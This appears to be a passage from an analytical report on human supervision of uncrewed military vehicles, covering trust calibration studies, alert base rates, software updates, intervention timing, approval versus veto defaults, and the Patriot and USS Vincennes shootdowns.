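A successful handover can also cause an accident if the two stations have different settings. In 2006 a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had frozen, so he switched control to the one beside it without matching the two sets of controls. A lever on the second console was set to shut off the fuel, and the engine stopped. In the strait, a boat handed over from the island to a ship may still have the island set as its home point. The receiving supervisor should have to confirm the home point and the time limits before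 taking control.

### The formation flight

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Shield AI dates the first formation flight by several of these jets to 26 October. News of the flight appeared in November 2026.

Shield AI, quoted in Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*, claimed two firsts in three weeks. It said Hivemind had carried out directives from an F-22 pilot, and had then enabled several uncrewed jets to fly in formation and execute "collaborative beyond-visual-range counter-air tactics". *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) uses the term "multi-ship", which can mean as few as two aircraft.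 Shield AI did not state how many aircraft took part or which models they were, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

The Air Force's October announcement covered only the F-22 pilot's flight with one YFQ-44A and, as Airforce Technology noted, gave no details of the software. Shield AI identified the software as Hivemind, and the account of the formation flight also comes from the company. The formation flight probably happened as described, since a supplier would be foolish to invent a flight by its customer's aircraft. But a company chooses which results to announce, and Shield AI did not say how many aircraft took part, so readers cannot judge how hard the coordination was.

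Keeping formation is easier than dividing a search, because each aircraft mainly has to hold its place relative to the others. The tactics may have required the jets to share tasks. To judge that, an outsider would need to know whether the jets chose their own roles or received them before take-off, and what the others did when one lost its link.

### What exercises have shown so far

NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy command that develops naval aircraft, describes a similar test in which two BQM-177A target drones flew with Hivemind on board. A virtual F/A-18, standing in for a crewed fighter, directed them to defend patrol areas against two simulated opponents. The test showed the software flying two real jets in one scenario, but not working with a real crewed fighter or against real opponents.

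A demonstration in Taiwan came closer to the work in the strait. Shield AI (2026) reports that three Mighty Hornet III aircraft searched a wide area in coordination, and that engineers at Taiwan's National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology prepared the software in under three months. This too is the maker's account. The most useful result would be a comparison of how much sea the three aircraft covered together and how much three would cover searching separately.

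In July 2026, US Air Force crews refuelled, loaded and relaunched the YFQ-44A during a dispersed-operations exercise lasting several days. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) says that Dutch personnel attended and that the Air Force's operational testers collected data, but gives no figures. The Dutch attendance doesn't show whether one country's control station can take over another's aircraft.

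A larger exercise, Emerald Flag in Florida, focuses on airborne networks and command and control. On 3 December an Air Force spokesperson confirmed that uncrewed jets had left Nevada to take part, according to Báo Mới's *UAV trợ chiến Mỹ tự bay gần 2.900 km*, a Vietnamese news report. Civilian flight-tracking data showed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s, which come from different makers. The announcements so far mostly establish that a flight took place. If the Air Force also publishes how often the four aircraft exchanged tasks or changed controllers, and how often that failed, other forces will be able to use the figures for planning.

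### Dividing the work in the strait

With so little field data, the force in the strait should combine the two methods. A planner at headquarters assigns search areas before launch, and vehicles keep to their areas when out of contact. When a ship goes silent later, the vehicles within radio range bid to investigate it, and the winner investigates and reports. Only vehicles whose orders let them leave their posts may bid. Headquarters can reassign any vehicle it can reach.

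The force can test this with little effort by recording every case in which two vehicles, or none, went to a ship. If most double visits involve one ship recorded as two tracks, better bidding software won't help, and the force should work on merging reports instead. It should also check how supervisors read the picture, because a supervisor who sees "93%" beside a tanker's name has no reason to suspect that the figure comes from three copies of one photograph.

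## Matching trust to what the machines can do

Suppose a supervisor in the strait learns that the "93%" beside a tanker's name came from three copies of one photograph. He may stop believing any percentage on his screen, including the well-founded ones. He would then have gone from trusting the software too much to trusting it too little. Both are failures of trust calibration, the match between how much people trust a machine and how well it performs in a given situation.

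*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. When people trust a machine beyond its abilities, they rely on it too much. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when its automatic navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. When people trust a machine less than its abilities justify, they use it too little. This happened in paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

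Trust needs more than good calibration on average. Lee and See also consider resolution, which is how much trust changes when performance changes. A supervisor who trusts software that is right 60% of the time about as much as software that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is their term for how closely trust follows a particular function at a particular moment. For example, it makes sense to trust a boat's steering at all hours but its ship recognition only in daylight.

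### Asking people and watching them

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and one can change without the other. A supervisor who is short of time may accept a software recommendation he doubts. Another may trust the software but overrule it because he trusts his own observations more.

The usual way to measure trust is a questionnaire, often about AI in general. A force would learn more by asking supervisors, "Of the next 100 names this software proposes at night, how many will be right?" If a supervisor answers 90 but the software's record at night is 70 out of 100, he overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

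To measure how much people rely on the software, the force has to watch what they do. The supervisor identifies a ship before seeing the software's proposal, then keeps or changes his answer. Only disagreements are informative, because when the two answers match, nobody can tell whether he would have followed the software.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes his answer when the software is right | 45 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
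| Changes his answer when the software is wrong | 10 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Changes altogether | 55 | 55 |
| Final answers that are right | 75 | 51 |

A and B follow the software equally often, but A is fairly good at telling when to follow it, while B does no better than chance. B over-relies in 55% of the cases where the software is wrong and under-relies in 45% of the cases where it is right. Counting how often people accept advice would not show this difference.

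This method also misses ships that the software never flags. To find out whether supervisors rely too much on the software when it flags nothing, someone has to check a sample of the ships it did not flag.

### One detector in two places

Suppose all the vehicles in the strait carry a detector that looks for ships on the coastguard's watch list. It flags 95% of the listed ships and 2% of the others. The first ship patrols the northern lane, where 1 vessel in 100 is on the list. The island watches an anchorage where 1 in 5 is. The share of alerts that are right depends on that proportion, *p*:

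*share of alerts that are right = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))*

| For every 10,000 vessels | Northern lane | Anchorage |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels on the list | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alerts | 95 | 1,900 |
| False alerts | 198 | 160 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 32% | 92% |
| Listed vessels the detector misses | 5 | 100 |
| Chance that an unflagged vessel is on the list | 1 in 1,941 | 1 in 79 |

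The detector works equally well in both places, yet two alerts in three are false in the lane and fewer than one in twelve at the anchorage. Supervisors on the ship rightly learn to doubt its alerts, while those on the island rightly learn to trust them. But a supervisor who transfers from the island to the ship may propose two innocent vessels to the coastguard for every listed one, and one who moves from the ship to the island may dismiss alerts that are nearly always correct.

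The last row shows the opposite pattern, with silence from the detector much safer in the lane than at the anchorage. A supervisor who moves to the island should therefore trust alerts more and silence less. People learn about alerts from experience because somebody goes to look at the ship, but they learn little about silence because nobody looks.

People also form opinions of machines they have never used, and Lee and See describe how reputation and gossip set their initial level of trust. In a dispersed force, the gossip comes from places where the same detector has a different record, so anyone who hears that it is useless should always ask where it was used.

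### When one boat's fault should count against the others

People who use several machines of one kind may trust all of them less after a fault in one. This is reasonable if the fault is in software the machines share, but not if it affects only one machine, such as salt on one boat's lens.

Suppose one of the island's two boats misidentifies several ships in a night, and a fault in the shared software is as likely to be the cause as a dirty lens. If the software is at fault, each of the other boats has a 30% chance of making the same kind of mistake that night. The island officer checks his other boat and finds nothing wrong, which lowers the chance of a software fault only from 50% to 41%. If headquarters checks all seven other boats and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. The island officer therefore has too little evidence to judge how much the mistakes should affect trust in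 the boats, and headquarters should tell him how the others performed.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

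Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to believe in AI but not enough to see its limits.

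That explanation may be right, but these percentages don't establish it. They combine changes for the better with changes for the worse, so Supervisors A and B would get the same score. The result at the top of the scale also comes from only 25 participants, those who answered both knowledge questions correctly. Participants who had done badly in the practice rounds provide more direct evidence. Among those with little background in AI, about half the changes corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Knowledge seems to help people choose which advice to take, at least when they are weak at the task.

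### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), they call the result the first direct experimental evidence on over-reliance in a military population.

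In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds with an AI adviser, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

So the cadets were about half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. The experiment can't show why. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the difference, but the academy also selects its students, and the public took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice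 scores should remove some of that difference, though perhaps not all.

Relying too little on machines is also a problem. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft. In their experiment, cadets and the public appeared to reject correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of the easier rounds with an AI adviser.

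This second comparison probably means little. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and an AI adviser in four ninths of those, would have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the published count is 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and a cadet who keeps that answer hasn't rejected any advice. The finding about wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because a cadet can switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice only if the two disagreed.

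Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Among the public, the description made almost no difference. The experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets were responding to the label. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and preferring a tested system would be sensible in service. But a detector that its maker has "extensively tested" at an anchorage would deserve the label and still mislead cadets in the lane.

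### What officers say about machines

The cadets followed wrong AI advice half as often as the public, although their average score for trust in AI was almost the same (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). Individual trust scores didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. The answers to one question did match the difference between the groups. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than people, more cadets disagreed than agreed, while the public tended to agree.

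Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low noticed only 18.7%. The high scorers should have been the poorer monitors. Lee and See suggest that people who trust easily may also adjust their trust more easily. Whatever the reason, a force that had chosen its supervisors for their low scores would have picked the worse monitors.

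Surveys of the US military by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow point to a similar mixture of attitudes. As Kahn and colleagues summarise them, respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and oversee it. Those answers are sensible, but they don't establish what the same officers would do with an alert at three in the morning if they didn't have the ten minutes needed to check it.

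Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, interviewed 17 Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian. They chose people from both headquarters and units because earlier observers had found different attitudes in the two. Interviews can explore reasons that a survey's fixed answers leave out. With 18 people, they can show the range of opinion in an army but not how common each opinion is.

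Officers' beliefs still matter, because they influence which machines an army buys and how it organises itself to use them. Neads and colleagues give the example of the French Army in 1940, whose tanks were in many respects better than Germany's. French officers doubted that briefly trained conscripts could carry out an attack, so they used the tanks in a defensive strategy that failed. A survey about tanks would not have revealed the officers' distrust of their own soldiers.

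A commander in the strait can use a survey to find where her supervisors disagree. If those on the ship expect 30 alerts in 100 to be right and those on the island expect 90, she should check whether alert accuracy really differs that much between the two places before trying to change anyone's mind.

### Displays of reasons and doubt

Software can help people calibrate their trust by showing the reasoning and uncertainty behind its recommendations. Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* with people who directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through a computer. The software recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Every participant carried out eight missions with each of three displays, which showed progressively more of the software's reasoning and uncertainty.

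The software's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As the display showed more information, participants performed better and trusted the software more, while their workload and response times didn't increase. The better performance suggests that they used the extra information to choose between plans. Without that improvement, higher trust in software that errs this often would normally be a bad sign.

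*Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) covers two studies in which trust rose as the display showed more information, but didn't rise any further when the researchers added information about uncertainty. That seems the right outcome, since an accurate display of uncertainty should make people trust the uncertain cases less.

A percentage on a display can be wrong, however. Suppose engineers set up the detector at the anchorage, where 92% of its alerts are right, and program it to show "92%" beside each one. In the lane, it would still show "92%", though only 32% of its alerts there are right. The only way to detect this error is to keep a local record of which alerts turn out to be correct. If the displayed percentages are accurate, about nine in ten of the alerts marked around 90% at a site should be correct.

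### Records, practice and joint training

Forces should keep a separate performance record for each place and condition. If the lane and the anchorage each have 10,000 vessels, 85% of their combined alerts are correct, but this figure misleads supervisors in both places because the share is 92% at the anchorage and only 32% in the lane. If rain doubles the rate of false alerts to 4%, those shares fall to 86% and 19%.

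Separate records fill slowly. If 100 vessels a day use the lane, the detector produces about three alerts a day, and a record of 100 alerts takes five weeks. After 30 alerts, a true rate of 32% could easily look like 20% or 45%. The force should therefore start with only a few categories, such as site, day or night, and clear or bad weather, and show the number of cases beside every percentage.

Records don't keep people alert. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people over-relied more on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore make supervisors worse at catching its remaining errors. The best remedy is practice with failures, because a crew that has never seen its system fail has little reason to doubt it. Over-reliance on automatic settings contributed to Patriot air-defence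 batteries shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003.

But practice can also make supervisors far too suspicious of the software if it errs in three cases out of eight during training and only one in fifty at sea. One solution is to hold short sessions with many failures, which teach people what each kind of failure looks like, and then continue the practice during ordinary watches. On those watches, the force adds a few old cases in which the software was wrong to the names awaiting confirmation, and tells the supervisor that a case was old as soon as he answers it. At two a watch, he will have seen 20 after ten watches, enough to show whether he catches most of them or hardly any. The old cases must never reach the shared map, because someone could send an aircraft to look for a ship that is no longer there.

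Joint training, in which people learn on the machines they will supervise, is harder to evaluate because it includes so much. The West Point results are consistent with such training being effective. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to be wary of very short courses, which may make people more willing to follow AI without making them better at judging it. For the force in the strait, the most useful exercise would be for each supervisor to work a few watches at a new site, with the site's record beside him, before he transfers there.

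If the force can adopt only one of these remedies at first, it should keep the records. Without them, nobody can check the percentages on a display, choose realistic failures for practice, or tell whether training has brought trust closer to the machines' actual performance.

### Is "trust" the right word?

Some people object to talking about trust in machines at all, because a detector that misses a ship has only failed, whereas a person who lets somebody down may have lied or stopped caring. They say people rely on machines and should keep the word "trust" for each other.

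Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" to refer to reliability, capability, sincerity and ethics. Performance trust, which consists of reliability and capability, suits machines better than moral trust, which consists of sincerity and ethics. The two can conflict. A weapon that holds back when civilians are near will attack less consistently than one that ignores them, so a unit that wants targets hit may have less performance trust in it, while anyone who cares about the law may have more moral trust in it. Wood also points out that peacekeepers may distrust the same highly lethal drone that a unit in a conventional war would trust.

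Performance trust is enough for software that identifies ships, and a force can compare that trust with the software's record. "Expected performance" means nearly the same thing and avoids the word "trust". Moral trust in a machine is mostly trust in the people who designed it and set its limits, and those people should have to justify it.

Wood's main proposal is to treat the people who work with these machines as handlers, like soldiers who work with military dogs, and to stop calling them "users". A handler can't see into the dog's mind, but after long experience with it, he can tell when it is likely to misbehave. He decides when to let it off the leash and answers for what it does. Wood wants handlers of AI systems to be present while engineers train the software, to try to trick or break it, to help find the cause of faults after a mission, and to have a say in retraining. An officer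 could order a handler to use the system, but the handler would have to hold it back if using it would be unlawful.

Massie (2016), a Royal Air Force officer, made this comparison in *Autonomy and the Future Force*, distinguishing an attack dog, which acts on its handler's command, from a dog that sniffs out explosives and leads the handler to them. The detector in the strait resembles the explosives dog, since it leads a supervisor to a ship and leaves him to find out whether the ship is on the list. Massie also argued that people should trust machines less and supervise them more closely in unfamiliar surroundings.

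Much of Wood's advice is good whatever people think of the comparison with dogs. Someone who has spent a week trying to fool a detector knows more about its weaknesses than someone who has read its manual. The proposal also makes a particular person responsible, which is better than leaving people unsure who should have intervened. But holding the handler responsible is fair only if the handler knows the risks and is free to refuse, as with anyone who deploys a machine.

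Familiarity is the weak point because it can lead to overtrust, where trust grows faster than the ability to predict. Wood's own example is that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, and he concedes in a footnote that owners aren't always as good at predicting what the animals will do. In the strait, a handler would learn what to expect from the detector in one place and keep those expectations when he moved to a place where they were wrong.

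The number of machines is also a problem. A dog handler usually has one dog, while a supervisor in the strait has four vehicles and may have different ones the next day. Shared software helps because what he learns on one boat applies to the others, but it also lets a single fault appear in all of them, which Wood recognises as a major difference from animals.

Another risk is that soldiers become attached to their machines. Wood quotes reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, although one purpose of such robots is to keep soldiers out of danger. He suggests pairing the handler with the software and treating each vehicle as replaceable. Yet he also wants handlers to regard the system as a collaborator, whether or not it is one. It would be safer to teach handlers how the system behaves without asking them to regard it as a collaborator,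 since people seem to become attached to machines without encouragement.

No trial has tested the handler model. Wood presents it as a sketch and leaves the details to later work with military professionals. A force could test it cheaply by having half its supervisors help train the software, then comparing how often each half follows wrong advice and rejects correct advice.

### After a software update

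A software update in harbour can change how an uncrewed boat behaves. Its supervisors then need to check that everything they have learned about the boat still holds, even if the new version is better.

Suppose the old software names 90 ships in 100 correctly. Its ten mistakes all involve ships seen from astern, so supervisors check all such ships by hand and the team gets all 100 right. An update corrects eight of these mistakes but introduces four new ones, on ships with deck cargo, which raises the software's score to 94. The supervisors still check only the ships seen from astern, so they catch the two remaining old mistakes but miss the four new ones. The team's score falls to 96 even though the software has improved.

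The average score would therefore hide what supervisors most need to know, which is where the software used to be right and is now wrong. After each update that could change what the software detects, proposes or does, the force should:

- run the old and new versions on the same stored cases from each site, and list every answer that changed
- show supervisors the new mistakes and let them practise on those before the next patrol
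- ask them again how often they expect the software to be right, and measure again how often they follow it when it is wrong
- start a new performance record for each place and condition
- review any permission that depended on the old error rates, such as letting a boat leave its post without asking

The new version needs its own record because adding its results to the old one can hide a decline for months. If 320 of 1,000 alerts were right under the old version and 5 of the first 50 are right under the new one, the combined figure is still 31%. The old record can serve as a rough guide at first, as long as nobody combines the two. Most of these steps are also needed after a change of camera or a move to new waters, where the software is the same but the ships are different.

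Dispersal makes software updates harder. Some vehicles would miss a new version sent over the links, just as some would miss an order, and a supervisor might then have two boats that look identical on his screen but make different mistakes. The force should install updates only in harbour or at base, one site at a time, and show the version beside each vehicle's name. When control of a vehicle passes to a site that uses a different version, the receiving supervisor should confirm the version as he confirms the home point.

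The supervisors at that site also need time to learn the new version. Until they have practised spotting its mistakes, they should check every name it proposes, as they would with an unfamiliar system. This checking takes longer than usual, so the force should install updates during a calm period.

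## Supervising and intervening under time pressure

A supervisor who notices a vehicle making a mistake may have only a minute or two to stop it. In a surge, when 60 events arrive every hour, he may not notice in time. The force can add up how long each part of an intervention takes to estimate beforehand which mistakes its people could stop.

### The time an intervention takes

Suppose an uncrewed boat with an out-of-date chart is following a tanker at 15 knots. The supervisor at headquarters has a correct map, which shows that the neighbouring state's waters begin one nautical mile ahead of the boat. At its current speed, the boat will enter them in four minutes.

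| Step | Supervisor may stop the boat himself | Supervisor must ask the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Understand what it is | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Decide | 10 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Get the order to the boat | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Boat slows and turns | 25 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Total | 100 seconds | 180 seconds |

The 20 seconds is the waiting time from the fan-out calculation, and the 90 seconds is the commander's usual decision time. The other figures are guesses, which a force would replace with its own measurements.

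Both totals are under 240 seconds, but they are averages. If the supervisor takes 90 seconds to notice instead of 20, asking the commander brings the total to 250 seconds, and the boat crosses the line. The supervisor should therefore have standing permission to stop any vehicle he supervises, since stopping a boat is easy to undo. That permission doesn't help when the link is down, which is 30% of the time. An order can also arrive too late for the vehicle to carry it out, for example when an aircraft no longer has the fuel for a detour.

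It is more practical to set the alarm based on how long an intervention takes. If a slow intervention takes 250 seconds, the alarm has to sound when the boat is just over one nautical mile from the line, or when an aircraft flying at 100 knots is about seven nautical miles from it.

People tend to underestimate how long it takes to understand a situation. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes a general who described supervising the Patriot air-defence system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years.

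### Sixty decisions and one commander

The commander needs 18 minutes to handle the events of a calm hour and 90 minutes to handle those of a surge, but her interventions start to come too late well before her time is full. If events arrive at random, each waits an average of 19 seconds for her attention at 12 events an hour, and 2 minutes 15 seconds at 30 an hour. At 36 an hour she can still just keep up, but the average wait is nearly seven minutes, and the boat crosses the line long before that.

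The force can respond in several ways, each with its own cost:

| Response to 60 events an hour | Time needed | What the force gives up |
|---|---|---|
| More deciders | 30 minutes each for three people | A single view of the strait, since two deciders may give conflicting orders |
| Grouped decisions | 54 minutes for one person | Attention to the unusual ship in a group |
| Wider delegation | 22.5 minutes for the 15 events that people keep | One or two more wrong decisions an hour, and awareness of what the machines are doing |
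| Slower operations | 41 minutes for one person, with 11 of the 24 vehicles out | More than half the coverage |

The second row assumes that 40 of the events come in groups of five similar ones, and that each group takes three minutes. Grouping suits events with a common cause, such as jamming that silences five ships at once. But if one of the five has switched off its transmitter deliberately, it gets the same treatment as the others. Grouping also leaves the commander busy 90% of the time, so it isn't enough by itself.

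The number of extra errors in the third row is based on assumed error rates of 5% for software and 2% for a person across the 45 events that software handles. Slower operations reduce the number of events that the force causes, such as two vehicles converging on one contact. Just as many tankers go silent, but people see fewer of them.

Wider delegation is still the best choice for this force because it is the only one of the four options that also works when units are out of contact. The force should train extra decision-makers as well, in case the software fails.

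### Waiting for a yes, or acting unless somebody says no

When people keep a say in how a vehicle responds to an event, the commander must choose between an approval default, under which the vehicle waits for a person to authorise the action, and a veto default, under which it acts unless somebody stops it in time. The Patriot missile system has both. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

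Suppose a vehicle in the strait proposes an action and allows 60 seconds for a reply. The link works 70% of the time, and when it works the supervisor answers 80% of proposals in time. He therefore answers 56% of all proposals in time and misses 44%. Suppose also that 10% of proposals are bad and that he always recognises them.

- Under a veto default, 4.4 of the 10 bad actions go ahead because he doesn't object in time.
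- Under an approval default, no bad action goes ahead, but 39.6 of the 90 good ones don't happen.

Approval is the better default if a bad action does more than nine times as much harm as missing a good one. This threshold depends only on the ratio of good proposals to bad ones. Faster answers reduce the harm under both defaults but don't change which is better. A needless closer look at a ship wastes some fuel, so a veto default is fine for that decision. Sending the coastguard to board an innocent ship is probably far more than nine times as bad as a delay, so boarding needs approval.

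In a 2026 opinion article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that slow review "creates an authority vacuum". If a system acts by default and finishes before anyone could intervene, the commander is responsible for the result but never made the decision. He wants a mechanism outside the AI software to hold each high-stakes action for a limited time and abort it if no authorisation arrives. Low-stakes, reversible actions could go ahead without approval. He also points out that a reviewer who sees steps one at a time may miss the serious harm they can add up to, because each step can look harmless.

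Oktenli is right about a commander who was counting on her veto. But a machine that stays within limits she set beforehand is acting on her decision, even if she is asleep. The vacuum exists only when nobody decided beforehand because everybody expected to review the decision later. Oktenli reports no trial of his remedy, which also assumes that doing nothing is the safer way to fail. That is usually true in the strait, but not for people under missile attack.

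### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The criteria, which covered missiles from all over the world, were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

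The crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. They could check very little:

- They queried the aircraft's identification system, which should have sent back a coded reply. It had a fault that the airmen didn't know about, and no reply came.
- They couldn't use a simpler code that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.
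- They couldn't see the wider air picture, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. US Central Command found no negligence and blamed the aircraft's faulty transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder fault as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training.

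Commanders then tried to add a human check. As Hawley describes it, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody made them ready. Some days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker then found a US Navy F-18.

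The human check failed because the officer didn't know, or had forgotten, which default applied. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he hadn't terminated the engagement after the launch. Hawley thinks that was unfair, since the crews in both incidents did what they were trained to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that largely automatic operation was a poor match for this war. It would have suited heavy missile attacks, but the batteries engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system wrongly classified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over the war, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The panel called for more operator oversight and control, better identification equipment and a better shared air picture.

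The Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for getting permission to be practical, and that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it didn't lengthen training substantially, and operators still moved on before they became proficient. Similar incidents occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

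Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he has some reason to see the shootings as proof that he was right. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry support his main point, since both criticised the training and the reliance on the system. He does not oppose automation, and he thinks an operator who insists on checking each missile could be overwhelmed when many arrive at once.

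### Correct data on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz with about 290 people on board. More human control would not have been enough to prevent this. The ship's combat system, AEGIS, recorded its sensor data, so investigators could compare it with what the crew had reported.

The crew of the ship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 told their captain that the airliner was an F-14 fighter, and later that it was descending towards the ship. But the data showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traces the F-14 identification to a brief signal that matched a code Iranian F-14s used. The signal may have come from another aircraft, possibly one on the ground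 at the airport.

The report that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain, because the petty officer who made it had a display in front of him that showed the aircraft climbing. Medical specialists suggested that he was under stress and already convinced he was watching an attack, so he rejected data that didn't fit. The captain's air-defence adviser could have checked the height on his own console but passed the report on without looking. He said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

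Time was short here too. The crew took 7 minutes and 5 seconds from detecting the airliner to deciding to fire. The captain knew about a possible threat for roughly four of those minutes, and had less than one minute left once the aircraft was within about ten miles. Meanwhile he was fighting Iranian gunboats, with one of his guns out of action. He supervised air defence through "command by negation", a form of veto default in which subordinates act unless the commander objects. The large screens in front of him couldn't show height, so he depended on what people told him.

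The captain's superiors disagreed about how much the mistaken report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the adviser's last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the issue, given the gunfight, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time. Both defended the captain's decision given the information he had. Crowe also recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have let the captain check the report at a glance.

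According to the investigation, AEGIS couldn't identify types of aircraft, although Kahn and colleagues describe the Vincennes crew as rejecting the system's correct identification. The system measured height and position correctly, and people drew the wrong conclusion. Unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted a machine that was wrong, the Vincennes crew trusted one another's mistaken judgments. In both cases, a second, independent look at the aircraft might have prevented the shooting. An account on the Iran Chamber Society's site says that another US ship nearby, the USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired, which would have left no time to pass that judgment on.

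### Human review in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry opened an AI centre in March 2026 with a stated approach of keeping a "human in the loop", according to LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026). Ukrainian systems vary widely in what that human reviews.

The Avengers system searches drone and camera footage for Russian equipment. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, it can identify up to 12,000 items a week, while people still validate the targets. The article raises the question of when exhausted analysts begin to "rubber-stamp" the system's suggestions.

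It is fair to ask whether the volume has outgrown review, but the figure of 12,000 isn't enough to tell. At 90 seconds each, 12,000 checks take 300 hours, which four people could complete in a week by working 12 hours every day. At ten minutes each, the checks take 2,000 hours and would need 24 people, which an army could provide. An outsider would also need to know how many analysts there are and how long they spend on each item, and the article gives neither. The article also says, without citing evidence, that rubber-stamping has happened in Gaza.

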